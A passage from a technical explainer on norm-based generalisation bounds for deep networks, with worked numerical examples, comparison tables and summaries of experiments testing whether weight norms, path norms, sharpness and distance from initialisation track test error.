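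But limiting the norm of each unit separately does not encourage a network to reuse features. Suppose one hidden unit detects edges and ten units in the next layer use its output. Giving each of the ten a private copy of the edge detector would not change the largest norm of any unit, whereas under weight decay each extra copy would add to the penalty. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, under a per-unit penalty, every function has a lowest-penalty network that is a tree, where each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They note that a per-unit penalty misses much of the inductive bias people want from deep learning, where lower layers should learn features that many later units can use.

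### A worked example

Suppose a network has five weight matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 10. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has this norm if its entries have a typical size of 0.01. Suppose also that the inputs have length 1 and that the network classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1.

The product of the norms is 100,000, and the factor for depth is 2⁴ = 16, so the bound on the complexity is 1.6 million divided by √m. The guarantee on test error is the share of training examples below the margin plus a term proportional to this complexity divided by the margin, so it is uninformative until the complexity is well below 1. A complexity bound of 1 requires 1.6 million squared, or about 2.6 trillion, examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the complexity bound is about 7,200.

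The theorem assumes a limit fixed in advance, whereas people usually train networks without one. To cover these networks, we can apply the theorem simultaneously to the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then use the smallest limit that the trained network satisfies. This at most doubles the norm in the bound and adds a small extra term.

Part of the 2.6 trillion comes from a loose proof, but a better proof would leave most of the problem. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out that every such class contains "ultra-thin" networks, with one unit in each layer. If the first unit's incoming weights have length 10 and every later weight is 10, the network computes 100,000 × φ(u·x), where u can be any vector of length 1. On m perpendicular inputs of length 1, the complexity of these functions is about 100,000/√(2m), which falls to 1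 only at 5 billion examples. The theorem does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so its guarantee has to cover this case.

### What a trace norm limit adds

The guarantee for Frobenius norms also holds when the trace norm of every layer is limited. A matrix's Frobenius norm never exceeds its trace norm, because the sum of the squares of its singular values is at most the square of their sum. Every network whose layers have trace norms of at most 10 therefore belongs to the class in the example, and the same bound applies.

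However, low rank does not provide the guarantee. The ultra-thin networks already have matrices of rank 1, for which all Schatten norms are equal. Replacing a Frobenius norm limit of 10 with a trace norm limit of 10 therefore keeps them all in the class, and the 5 billion examples are still necessary.

Stating the guarantee in terms of the trace norm makes it weaker for matrices of higher rank. Suppose each matrix in the example has 25 singular values equal to 2 and the rest zero. Its Frobenius norm is √(25 × 4) = 10 and its trace norm is 50. Replacing 10 with 50 raises the number of examples the 2015 bound requires to 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

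In matrix completion, by contrast, a limit on the trace norm can allow learning from far fewer observations than a limit on the Frobenius norm. An n by n table with entries of typical size 1 has a Frobenius norm of n. The class of all matrices with Frobenius norm at most n has complexity n/√s after s observations, which falls below 1 only when s exceeds n², the number of entries in the table. With a limit on the trace norm, about rn observations are enough for a table of rank r, ignoring logarithms. This theorem therefore doesn't extend the argument for the trace norm in matrix problems to the layers of a deep network.

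### Bounds based on spectral norms

The Frobenius bound multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, so it grows with both the size and the number of each matrix's singular values. In the example, each matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of 100, which is its squared spectral norm, 4, times the number of singular values, 25. Over five layers, the factors of 25 alone multiply to about 9.8 million.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found a way to add these factors instead. Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i, and let b_i be the sum, over its units, of the lengths of their incoming weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the test error is the share of training examples with a margin below γ plus

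(B / (γ√m)) × (s₁ × … × s_d) × ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_d/s_d)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The bound holds with high probability for all margins and all weights at once. It assumes independent examples and fixed activation functions, such as the ReLU, that map zero to zero and have a limited slope.

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network in the class gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The logarithm of the list's length plays the same role as ln N in the guarantee for a class of N models. Bartlett and colleagues build the list layer by layer. A small error in one layer's output grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer, which produces the product of spectral norms. The list's length is the product of the number of choices for each layer, so its logarithm is a sum over layers, which is where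 the terms b_i/s_i appear.

In the example, suppose that every matrix is 1,000 by 1,000 with rows of equal length. (A real output layer would have only one row per label.) Each row has length 0.316, so b_i is about 316 and b_i/s_i about 158. The sum over five layers is about 1,770, and the product of the spectral norms is 2⁵ = 32. Multiplying the two and squaring gives about 3.2 billion examples, which is 800 times fewer than the 2015 bound gives but still 64,000 times the size of CIFAR-10. Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare the margins of trained networks, and did not present it as a way to compute a single number.

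The theorem also lets us measure each layer's b_i from a reference matrix chosen in advance instead of from zero. For residual networks, the identity matrix is a sensible reference because each layer makes only a small correction to its input.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound with a simpler proof. PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for models whose weights include random noise. Before seeing the data, we choose a distribution over weights, here Gaussian noise centred on zero. After training, we add noise of the same size to the trained weights, which gives a second distribution. The guarantee weakens as the distance between the two distributions grows. For noise of standard deviation σ, this distance is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so the guarantee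 is better for a network that tolerates more noise.

The main step is to work out how much noise a network tolerates. Suppose we add to each of the d matrices a change whose spectral norm is at most 1/d of the matrix's own. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the output then moves by at most

e × B × (product of spectral norms) × (sum of the relative changes)

where e is about 2.72. If five layers each change by 1%, the output moves by at most 14% of the largest value it could have. They then choose σ so that, at least half the time, the noise moves every score by less than a quarter of the margin. The spectral norm of a random H by H matrix grows with √H, so the width appears in the result. Ignoring logarithms, the number of examples needed is

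(B²/γ²) × d² × H × (s₁ × … × s_d)² × (‖W₁‖_F²/s₁² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²/s_d²)

In the example this is 25 × 1,000 × 1,024 × 125, or 3.2 billion again. The two results agree because the rows are equally long and the layers are alike. Bartlett and colleagues show that the PAC-Bayes bound is never better than theirs, apart from logarithmic factors, and Neyshabur and colleagues accept this. They also acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy obtained much tighter guarantees in 2017 by computing a PAC-Bayes bound numerically for a given network.

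Counting parameters gives a better guarantee than either formula in the example. Neyshabur and colleagues compare their bound with the standard guarantee for ReLU networks, which needs on the order of d²H² examples, here 25 million. They find that even in the best case, where the product of the spectral norms times B is about equal to the margin, the norm bound can be better only if the Frobenius norm of each layer is well below √(H/d) times its spectral norm. The example meets this condition, because each layer's Frobenius norm is 10 and the threshold is 28. But the product of the spectral norms is 32 times the margin, which multiplies the number of examples needed by 1,024. Without that factor, the norm bound would need about 3 million.

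### Removing the dependence on depth

The factor of 2 per layer in the 2015 bound remained an open problem. Neyshabur and colleagues gave an example with three data points in which combining units and then applying the ReLU raises the complexity from 12/16 to 13/16. An argument that bounds each layer's complexity by that of the layer before must therefore include a factor greater than 1 at each layer.

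Golowich and colleagues avoided the exponential loss by passing on a different quantity. They take the exponential of λ times the best agreement with the random signs, average it over all signs, and remove the layers from this average. Each layer still costs a factor of 2. At the end they take a logarithm and divide by λ, which turns 2^d into (d ln 2)/λ. With the best choice of λ, the bound becomes

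R ≤ P × B × (√(2 ln 2 × d) + 1) / √m

For five layers, the depth factor falls from 16 to 3.6, and the worked example needs about 130 billion training examples. For 50 layers, the factor falls much further, from about 560 trillion to 9.3.

They also removed depth from the bound, under a stronger assumption that makes low rank relevant again. Suppose the product of the layers' trace norms, or of any other Schatten p-norms with finite p, is at most M, and the product of their spectral norms is at least Γ. A Schatten norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so each layer's ratio of Schatten norm to spectral norm is at least 1, and the product of these ratios is at most M/Γ. At least one of the first r layers must therefore have a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r).

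If M/Γ = 100 and r = 100, some layer has a ratio of at most 1.047. For Frobenius norms, the squares of its other singular values then add up to less than 10% of the square of its largest. The layer is close to a matrix of rank 1, so replacing it with one changes the output only a little. A rank-1 layer passes a single number to the layers above it, however many there are, and functions of one number with a limited slope have a small capacity. The complexity of the whole network is therefore close to that of its first r layers.

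The resulting bound does not depend explicitly on width or depth, but it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, m, instead of the square root. Ignoring constants and logarithms of m, the depth-free bound is better only when the number of layers, d, exceeds √m, which is more than 220 layers for 50,000 examples. The depth-free bound also requires the product of the layers' norms to stay constant as layers are added, which Golowich and colleagues call "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product is at least 2^d.

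Their lower bounds show how far such results could go. For networks of width H whose layers have limited Schatten p-norms, the complexity can be as large as a constant times

B × (product of the norms) × H^max(0, ½ − 1/p) / √m

With the spectral norm, the bound grows with the width H as √H, so limiting spectral norms alone can't give a guarantee that is independent of network size. With the trace norm or the Frobenius norm, the bound doesn't depend on width, but it still contains the product of the layers' norms. The construction uses activation functions that act on a whole layer at once, so it doesn't show whether these results hold for ReLU networks.

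Limits on spectral norms are enough to bound a network's capacity if the bound may depend on the number of inputs, but the bound is very weak when there are many inputs. Limiting the spectral norms limits the network's slope, and the complexity of the class of all functions with a limited slope shrinks as m^(−1/D) for m training examples and D inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so halving this complexity would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images.

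*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound for deep networks that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and only the spectral norms of the later layers. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, but it depends exponentially on the norm and the accuracy. For the simpler class of predictors behind this result, with a norm limit of B, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε is about 2 to the power of B²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2¹⁰⁰. A matching lower bound shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable for a bound that does not depend on size.

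### Bounds for nearly low-rank weights

None of these bounds tightens much when a network's weight matrices have low rank. The October 2025 bounds by Ledent and colleagues do, because they combine a limit on norms with a count of parameters.

The proof splits each weight matrix at a threshold on its singular values. The part above the threshold has few singular values, so its rank is low and we can bound its capacity by counting parameters. The part below may have full rank, but its norm is small, so a norm-based bound works well. A limit on the Schatten p-norm controls how many singular values can exceed the threshold, and the best threshold balances the two parts. The final bound allows a different p between 0 and 2 for each layer, and we can choose these values after training.

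With p = 0 the bound depends on rank alone. The number of examples needed is on the order of

d × (sum over layers of (inputs + outputs) × rank)

In the example, every layer has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and rank 25, which gives 5 × 5 × 2,000 × 25, or 1.25 million. The table compares this with the other bounds for the same network. The last three rows leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the true requirements are higher.

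| Bound | What it depends on | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms, 2015 | Product of norms, factor of 2 per layer | 2.6 trillion |
| Frobenius norms, 2017 | Product of norms, square root of depth | 130 billion |
| Spectral norms, 2017 | Product of spectral norms, sum of row lengths | 3.2 billion |
| Parameter count | Width and depth | 25 million |
| Low rank, 2025, with p = 0 | Width, depth and rank | 1.25 million |

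With p = 1, the trace norm enters a capacity bound for deep networks through its connection with rank. Each layer contributes a power of the ratio of its trace norm to its spectral norm. In the example, this ratio is 25, the same as the rank, but it can be much smaller than the rank if most singular values are tiny. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with one singular value of 2 and 999 of 0.01 has full rank, but its ratio is about 6.

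The drawback of a higher p is that the width and the spectral norms of the whole network matter more. The number of examples needed grows with the product of the spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), which is 0 for p = 0, ⅔ for p = 1 and 1 for p = 2. A positive p therefore helps only if the matrices are close to low rank and the spectral norms are moderate.

Ledent and colleagues tested this on networks they had pushed towards low rank. For MNIST they used three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 units, placed four linear layers before each, and chose the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. As width increased, accuracy and the generalisation gap hardly changed, and Ledent and colleagues' bounds grew more slowly than the competing ones. Results were similar for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where they also held the spectral norms at 1. For the widest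 of these networks, the best p was often 0 in the convolutional layers and moderate in the fully connected ones. All the comparisons leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the bounds grow but not whether any of them guarantees a low error.

Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds still give no usable guarantee for large networks unless the bounds are aggressively optimised. They attribute this to a limitation of all bounds that cover a whole class of networks and ignore how training chooses among them. Their theorems also require the weight matrices to have low rank, while most research on low rank in trained networks concerns the values that the layers compute. The theorems do not cover transformers.

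Among bounds built on Frobenius norms, Ledent and colleagues single out a 2022 result by Biggs and Guedj that does give usable numbers in several cases. It has no extra factor for width, but it covers only two-layer networks with one of two smooth activation functions. It also replaces the network's training error with an average over randomly drawn weights.

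## Do the norms of trained networks track their test error?

Norm-based bounds usually require far more training examples than anyone has to guarantee a low error for a real network. The norms could still be informative if they are lower in networks that predict better. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in 2017 and 2018 by training networks, measuring their norms and comparing them with test error.

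### What a measure has to explain

In their 2017 paper, Neyshabur and colleagues list three findings that a good measure of complexity should explain, and what each one implies:

1. A network can fit true labels or random labels perfectly, but it predicts well only after training on true ones. The measure should be much lower for true labels.
2. Test error can keep falling as a network gets wider, even after training error has reached zero. The measure should fall too.
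3. Two optimisation methods can both reach zero training error on the same data and still give different test errors. The measure should be lower for the network that predicts better.

The number of weights explains none of these cases, because it is the same for both networks in the first and third and rises in the second.

A raw norm would mostly reflect how long training ran, so Neyshabur and colleagues divided each norm by the margin. Their results were similar when they let anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of the training examples fall below the margin.

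### The four measures

The 2017 experiments compare four norms. The table gives each one for a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The network's first weight matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and its second is the identity matrix.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value in the example | Does its capacity bound also grow with width? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Multiply the layers' Frobenius norms | √10 × √2 ≈ 4.47 | No |
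| ℓ1 path norm | Multiply the weights along each route from input to output, then add the absolute values | 3 + 1 = 4 | No |
| ℓ2 path norm | Square the product for each route, add the squares and take the square root | √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16 | Yes |
| Spectral norm | Multiply the layers' spectral norms | 3 × 1 = 3 | Yes |

Each capacity bound is proportional to the squared norm divided by the squared margin, times a factor that depends on depth. The bounds for the ℓ2 path norm and the spectral norm also contain the product of the layers' widths. For a network with 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs, that product is 10,000. Neyshabur and colleagues left the width and depth factors out of their plots. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between networks of the same shape, but it matters a great deal when the width changes.

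None of the four measures is the trace norm of a weight matrix. The two matrices in the example have trace norms of 4 and 2, whose product is 8. Low Frobenius norms do not guarantee low trace norms, since the trace norms of 1,000 by 1,000 matrices with the same Frobenius norm can differ by a factor of about 32. The experiments therefore test the general idea that low norms go with low test error, but provide little evidence about the trace norm in particular.

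### True labels and random labels

For the first test, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a version of VGG, a standard convolutional network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with either true or random labels. They used dropout after each group of layers and no weight decay. They trained each network until its loss was below 0.0001, and every network fitted its training set perfectly.

Neyshabur and colleagues expected the complexity of networks trained on random labels to grow almost in proportion to the number of examples, because each random label is a separate fact to memorise. With true labels, an extra example should add little once the network has learned the pattern. As expected, all four measures were higher for random labels, and the difference increased with the size of the training set. The difference was clearest for the Frobenius norm and the ℓ2 path norm.

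These networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the input to each unit to a standard range during training. The size of the weights before this rescaling does not affect the function, so the raw weights could have been misleading. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore converted each network into an equivalent one without batch normalisation before measuring it. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile generalisation measures are, proves that changing the schedule of step sizes and weight decay can make the weights of batch-normalised networks arbitrarily large while the function stays the same at every training step.

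### Different solutions with zero training error

Neyshabur and colleagues trained VGG networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images together with a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images. They varied the size of the confusion set to get several solutions that fit the same correctly labelled data. Every network had zero error on that data, but test error and the norms both rose as the confusion set grew.

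This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the networks with higher norms also had more random labels to memorise. That makes the experiment close to a repeat of the first one. It doesn't show that norms can be used to distinguish two networks trained on identical data with different optimisation methods, which was the third finding on the list.

In an earlier experiment, *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) did change the optimisation method. Its motivation was that a gradient descent step can have very different effects on two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, the input is 1, and the loss falls by 1 for each increase of 1 in the output. With a = b = 1, the output is 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 1.1 and the output to 1.21.

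Rescaling the weights to a = 10 and b = 0.1 also gives an output of 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the step changes a only to 10.01 but raises b from 0.1 to 1.1, which increases the output to about 11.

Path-SGD corrects for this by dividing each weight's step by a number. To get that number, it multiplies together the other weights on each route through the weight, squares each product, and adds up the squares. In the example, the number for a is b², and the number for b is a². From a = 10 and b = 0.1, the step gives a = 11 and b = 0.11, so the output is 1.21, the same as for the balanced network. A deep network has an enormous number of routes, but one forward and one backward pass can compute all the sums. This takes about as much computation as processing one more example, or roughly 1% extra for a batch of 100.

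The Path-SGD update rule comes from the ℓ2 path norm, which stays the same when the units are rescaled. Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given change in the weights. Path-SGD approximates the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given change in the products of weights along the network's paths, treating each weight as if the others were fixed.

In his thesis, Neyshabur justifies concentrating on this kind of rescaling by proving that, for almost all weights, it accounts for every direction in which the weights can move without changing the function, provided that the inputs activate enough different paths through the network. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has 10 weights. Rescaling its four hidden units accounts for four of the directions in which the weights can move, leaving at most six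 that change the function.

The 2015 experiments compared Path-SGD with stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately. The networks had two hidden layers of 4,000 units and were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When the initial weights were unbalanced, the error of the two older methods was often too high to fit on the plots, while Path-SGD's error curve was the same as with balanced weights.

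Path-SGD also did well from balanced starting weights. It often reached a given training loss sooner, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower. On CIFAR-100 without dropout, though, stochastic gradient descent did slightly better. Neyshabur's thesis also reports gains over stochastic gradient descent for recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time.

Path-SGD could find a better solution even when both methods reached zero training error, but a low path norm may not have been the reason. The 2015 paper reports losses and errors but not the norms of the final networks.

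### Width

Neyshabur and colleagues then repeated the 2014 width experiment on MNIST and computed the norms as well. Test error again kept falling with width.

The Frobenius, spectral, ℓ1 path and ℓ2 path norms all fell as the network grew to 128 units. Beyond that, the Frobenius norm and the ℓ1 path norm rose while test error continued to fall. The spectral norm also rose somewhat beyond 512 units. The ℓ2 path norm followed the test error better, but its capacity bound includes the width as a factor. The width grows eightfold from 128 to 1,024 units, and the squared norm did not fall enough for the bound to improve.

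So the norms with bounds independent of width rose in wide networks, and the one norm that did not rise had a bound that got worse. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the measures they examined could not fully explain how networks generalise. The result also weakens the analogy with matrix factorisation, which implies that the smallest norm needed to fit the data cannot rise with width. The norms of the networks that gradient descent found did rise.

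### Sharpness

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested sharpness, a measure that is not a norm. Keskar and colleagues proposed it in 2016. Sharpness is the largest increase in training loss that small changes to the weights can cause, and the idea is that a solution that tolerates such changes should generalise better. The 2017 experiments let each weight w change by up to 0.0005 × (|w| + 1) and used 2,000 steps of gradient ascent to search for the most harmful combination of changes.

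Sharpness alone tracked test error poorly. In the smaller cases that Neyshabur and colleagues tried, the networks trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, even though they generalised worse. Sharpness also failed to track test error in the experiment with confusion sets.

One problem is that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. The function abx is the same with a = b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01. At x = 1, however, the allowed changes to the weights can move the output by about 0.002 in the first case and about 0.05 in the second.

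A norm can correct for this, and PAC-Bayes theory shows how to combine the two. Let w be the list of all the trained weights, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, the average test loss of the noisy network is at most

training loss + expected sharpness + 4√((‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ))/m)

Expected sharpness is the average increase in training loss that the noise causes. Suppose the squared weights add up to 10,000 and there are 50,000 training examples. The last term is then about 12.6 when σ = 0.1, 1.3 when σ = 1, and 0.6 when σ = 2. More noise makes this term smaller but increases the expected sharpness.

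Dziugaite and Roy searched numerically for the noise that gives the best bound. Neyshabur and colleagues chose not to, because the formula combines its two terms, expected sharpness and a norm term, only loosely. Instead, they varied the noise and plotted expected sharpness against the norm term, which gives a curve for each network, where lower is better.

Expected sharpness and norms together did better than sharpness alone. The curves of expected sharpness against norm were clearly lower for true labels than for random ones. In the experiment with confusion sets, networks with higher test error had higher norms at the same expected sharpness. But on MNIST the curves improved only up to 128 units, so the combination, like the norms alone, did not explain the effect of width beyond that size. Neyshabur and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear choice yet", although some combination of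 expected sharpness and norms seemed to capture much of the behaviour.

The 2017 paper also asks what makes a deep network tolerate noise. It gives three conditions:

- Successive layers must not nearly cancel each other.
- A small change in the weights must switch only a few ReLUs on or off.
- No unit may have incoming weights much larger than is typical for its layer.

If all three conditions hold, they imply a bound on expected sharpness that does not grow exponentially with depth, unlike most bounds that multiply norms. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the conditions held with moderate constants in a 10-layer network with more than 10 million weights, trained on MNIST. However, the norm term in the simplified guarantee then contains the number of weights times the square of the depth, so the guarantee is no better than counting parameters unless the network tolerates a lot of noise.

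### Distance from the starting weights

A year later, Neyshabur and colleagues found a likely reason why the norms rose with width. Training starts from random weights, and a wider network has more of them. If each hidden unit's incoming weight vector starts with length 1, the first weight matrix of a network with h hidden units has a Frobenius norm of √h before training, which is about 11 for 128 units and 181 for 32,768.

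Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured how far training moved the weights from their initial values. They trained networks with one hidden layer of between 8 and 32,768 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, as width grew, the Frobenius norm of the first matrix fell and then rose, as in 2017, but its distance from the initial matrix kept falling. A unit's trained weights were almost perpendicular to its initial weights in small networks, but pointed in almost the same direction in large ones.

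They explain this by pointing out that a very wide network is close to a convex neural network, which has infinitely many units and trains only the output weights. The hidden weights of the wide network therefore need to change little. Wider networks also needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given loss.

Neyshabur and colleagues define two quantities for each hidden unit. Unit capacity is the distance between the unit's trained and initial incoming weights, and unit impact is the length of its outgoing weight vector. The main term in their capacity bound is the sum, over all hidden units, of the product of the two.

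In a network with 100 units, each with a capacity and an impact of 0.1, the sum of capacity times impact over the units is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With 10,000 units and values of 0.01, it is still 1. So the sum stays constant if both quantities shrink in proportion to 1/√h, where h is the number of units, and it falls if they shrink faster. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Neyshabur and colleagues found that both shrank faster than 1/√h.

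The proof works because it treats each hidden unit separately, where the earlier proofs treated a whole layer at once. Its first result requires limits on every unit's capacity and impact before training. To cover any trained network, Neyshabur and colleagues apply it to many possible sets of limits at the same time, and this changes the form of the bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with inputs of length 1, the test error is at most the share of training examples that miss the margin γ, with partial credit for those that come close, plus

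√c × ‖V‖_F × (‖U − U₀‖_F + ‖U₀‖₂) / (γ√m) + √(h/m)

Here U is the matrix of incoming weights, U₀ is U before training, V is the matrix of outgoing weights, c is the number of classes, and ‖U₀‖₂ is the spectral norm of U₀. The last term arises because the bound must hold for all possible limits at once. It is about 0.8 for 32,768 units and 50,000 images, and would eventually dominate the bound for wider networks. A second theorem in the paper removes most of this term, but its other terms are looser.

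Neyshabur and colleagues compared this bound with five others, including the parameter count, the product of Frobenius norms and the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues. They included all constants and logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, only the new bound kept falling up to the widest networks, which have about 100 million weights. The other norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose steeply. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues also measures distance from the starting weights, but it sums the units' distances instead of their squared distances. When all units move equally far, this makes it larger by a factor of √h.

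The new bound's values are still too high to guarantee anything about test error. On CIFAR-10, it became smaller than the parameter-counting bound only beyond 1,024 hidden units. A network of that size has more than 3 million weights, so both bounds were probably in the millions there, compared with 50,000 training images. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the values are much larger than the number of training examples, but argue that they are useful for comparing networks.

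As with the 2014 results, any quantity that falls with width would have matched the test error. Margins divided by the new measure also differed clearly between true and random labels, which gives some further support. The published version is more cautious than the first version. Neyshabur et al. (2019), in *The Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, write that the bound follows test error "within the range reported in the experiments" and could "partly explain" why larger networks do better.

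Golowich and colleagues had proved that Rademacher complexity can grow with width when only the spectral norms are bounded. The 2018 paper also shows that this growth occurs in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the spectral norms of the two matrices are at most s₁ and s₂, and the inputs have length 1, the Rademacher complexity can be as large as a constant times s₁s₂√(h/m).

### Bounds below 1 for wide networks

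Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, improved the 2018 result by keeping the sum over units in the final bound. For a network with one output, their main term is a path norm measured from the initial weights, which is the sum over all units of each unit's capacity times its impact. Their bound depends only logarithmically on width, so it has no √(h/m) term.

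The sum is never larger than the product of the two Frobenius norms, and it can be much smaller. For example, if a network has 10,000 hidden units, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01, and training moves the incoming weights of only one unit, by a distance of 1, then the sum is 0.01. The outgoing weights have a Frobenius norm of 1 and the first matrix has moved a distance of 1, so the product is 1.

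Lei and Xie tested the bound on two-class problems, telling 1 from 7 in MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). Their networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden units on MNIST, and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The bound was below 1 even for networks with far more weights than training images.

The bounds have improved numerically, though on easier tasks than those of 2018. With two equally common classes, guessing is wrong half the time, so a bound below 1 may still be worse than guessing. Lei and Xie also stopped training once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes (20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10). The networks therefore did not have to fit their data perfectly, and short training tends to leave weights close to where they started.

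This bound and the 2018 one cover networks with a single hidden layer, and such results are hard to extend to deeper networks. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites a recent bound for deep networks trained by gradient descent that still grows exponentially with the number of layers.

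## Have norm-based measures held up in later tests?

The 2017 and 2018 experiments compared small sets of networks and usually varied one thing, such as the width or the share of random labels. Later studies compared thousands of networks, looked for settings where the measures fail, and examined whether any bound of this kind could succeed.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison, covering about 40 measures, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They gave seven training settings (batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser) three values each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Repeat runs and a second set of images brought the total above 10,000 networks. Training stopped at the same low loss each time, so nearly all the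 networks fitted more than 99% of their training images. Neyshabur had proposed several of the measures, so the study was not independent, though much of what it found went against his earlier work.

They scored each measure by rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is exactly backwards. A score over all the networks can mislead, because a measure that detected only depth would get 0.362. They therefore added a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this score.

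| Measure | All networks | Controlled score | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Frobenius norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
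| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |

The spectral-norm bound, which is close to the one Bartlett and colleagues proved, tended to be lower for networks that generalised worse, whichever setting varied. Distance from the starting weights also tended to be lower for those networks overall, even when only the width changed (−0.166), although it had explained the effect of width in the one-hidden-layer networks of 2018. Dropout accounts for part of the failure. Raising the dropout rate usually narrows the generalisation gap, but in these networks it also made the weights larger.

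The path norm was the only norm with a positive score in all seven settings. However, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018) had already reported in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* that it followed the generalisation gap in small networks, but less well as width and depth grew. They attributed this to redundancy among the routes from input to output. In a network with three inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, for example, the weight products along four of the six routes determine the other two. Their replacement norm uses only such a minimal set of routes, and it followed the gap more consistently in their experiments.

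*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's performance across settings. A theory that fails badly in even a few settings is wrong about something, and an average hides where it fails. The study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each. Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization for every pair of seeds.

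A few bounds based on Frobenius norms failed by rising as the training set grew, mostly for shallow, narrow networks. The measures had little to predict when width varied, because the generalisation gap changed by more than random noise in only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than other measures did.

Rejecting a measure for one failure among hundreds of comparisons is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that any useful theory has a limited scope. Their more basic point is that a small norm can accompany low error without causing it. For a linear classifier that separates the training data with the widest possible margin, one can prove a good bound on the error from the length of the weight vector. Doubling the weights after training loosens the bound but changes none of the predictions. The small norm results from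 training on data that are easy to separate, so it can predict low error under some conditions and be uninformative under others.

### Norms that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a similar problem in larger networks. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using one image per step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With m training images, test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m.

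The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues contain both quantities, and these bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, where m is the number of training images. At these rates, training on 16 times as many images would reduce the test error to about 30% of its previous value but make the bounds more than six times larger. A bound based on the number of parameters does better here, because that number stays fixed and the bound shrinks as 1/√m. The growth of the norm-based bounds depends on how the networks are trained, and they behaved better with larger batches.

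### A case where no uniform bound works

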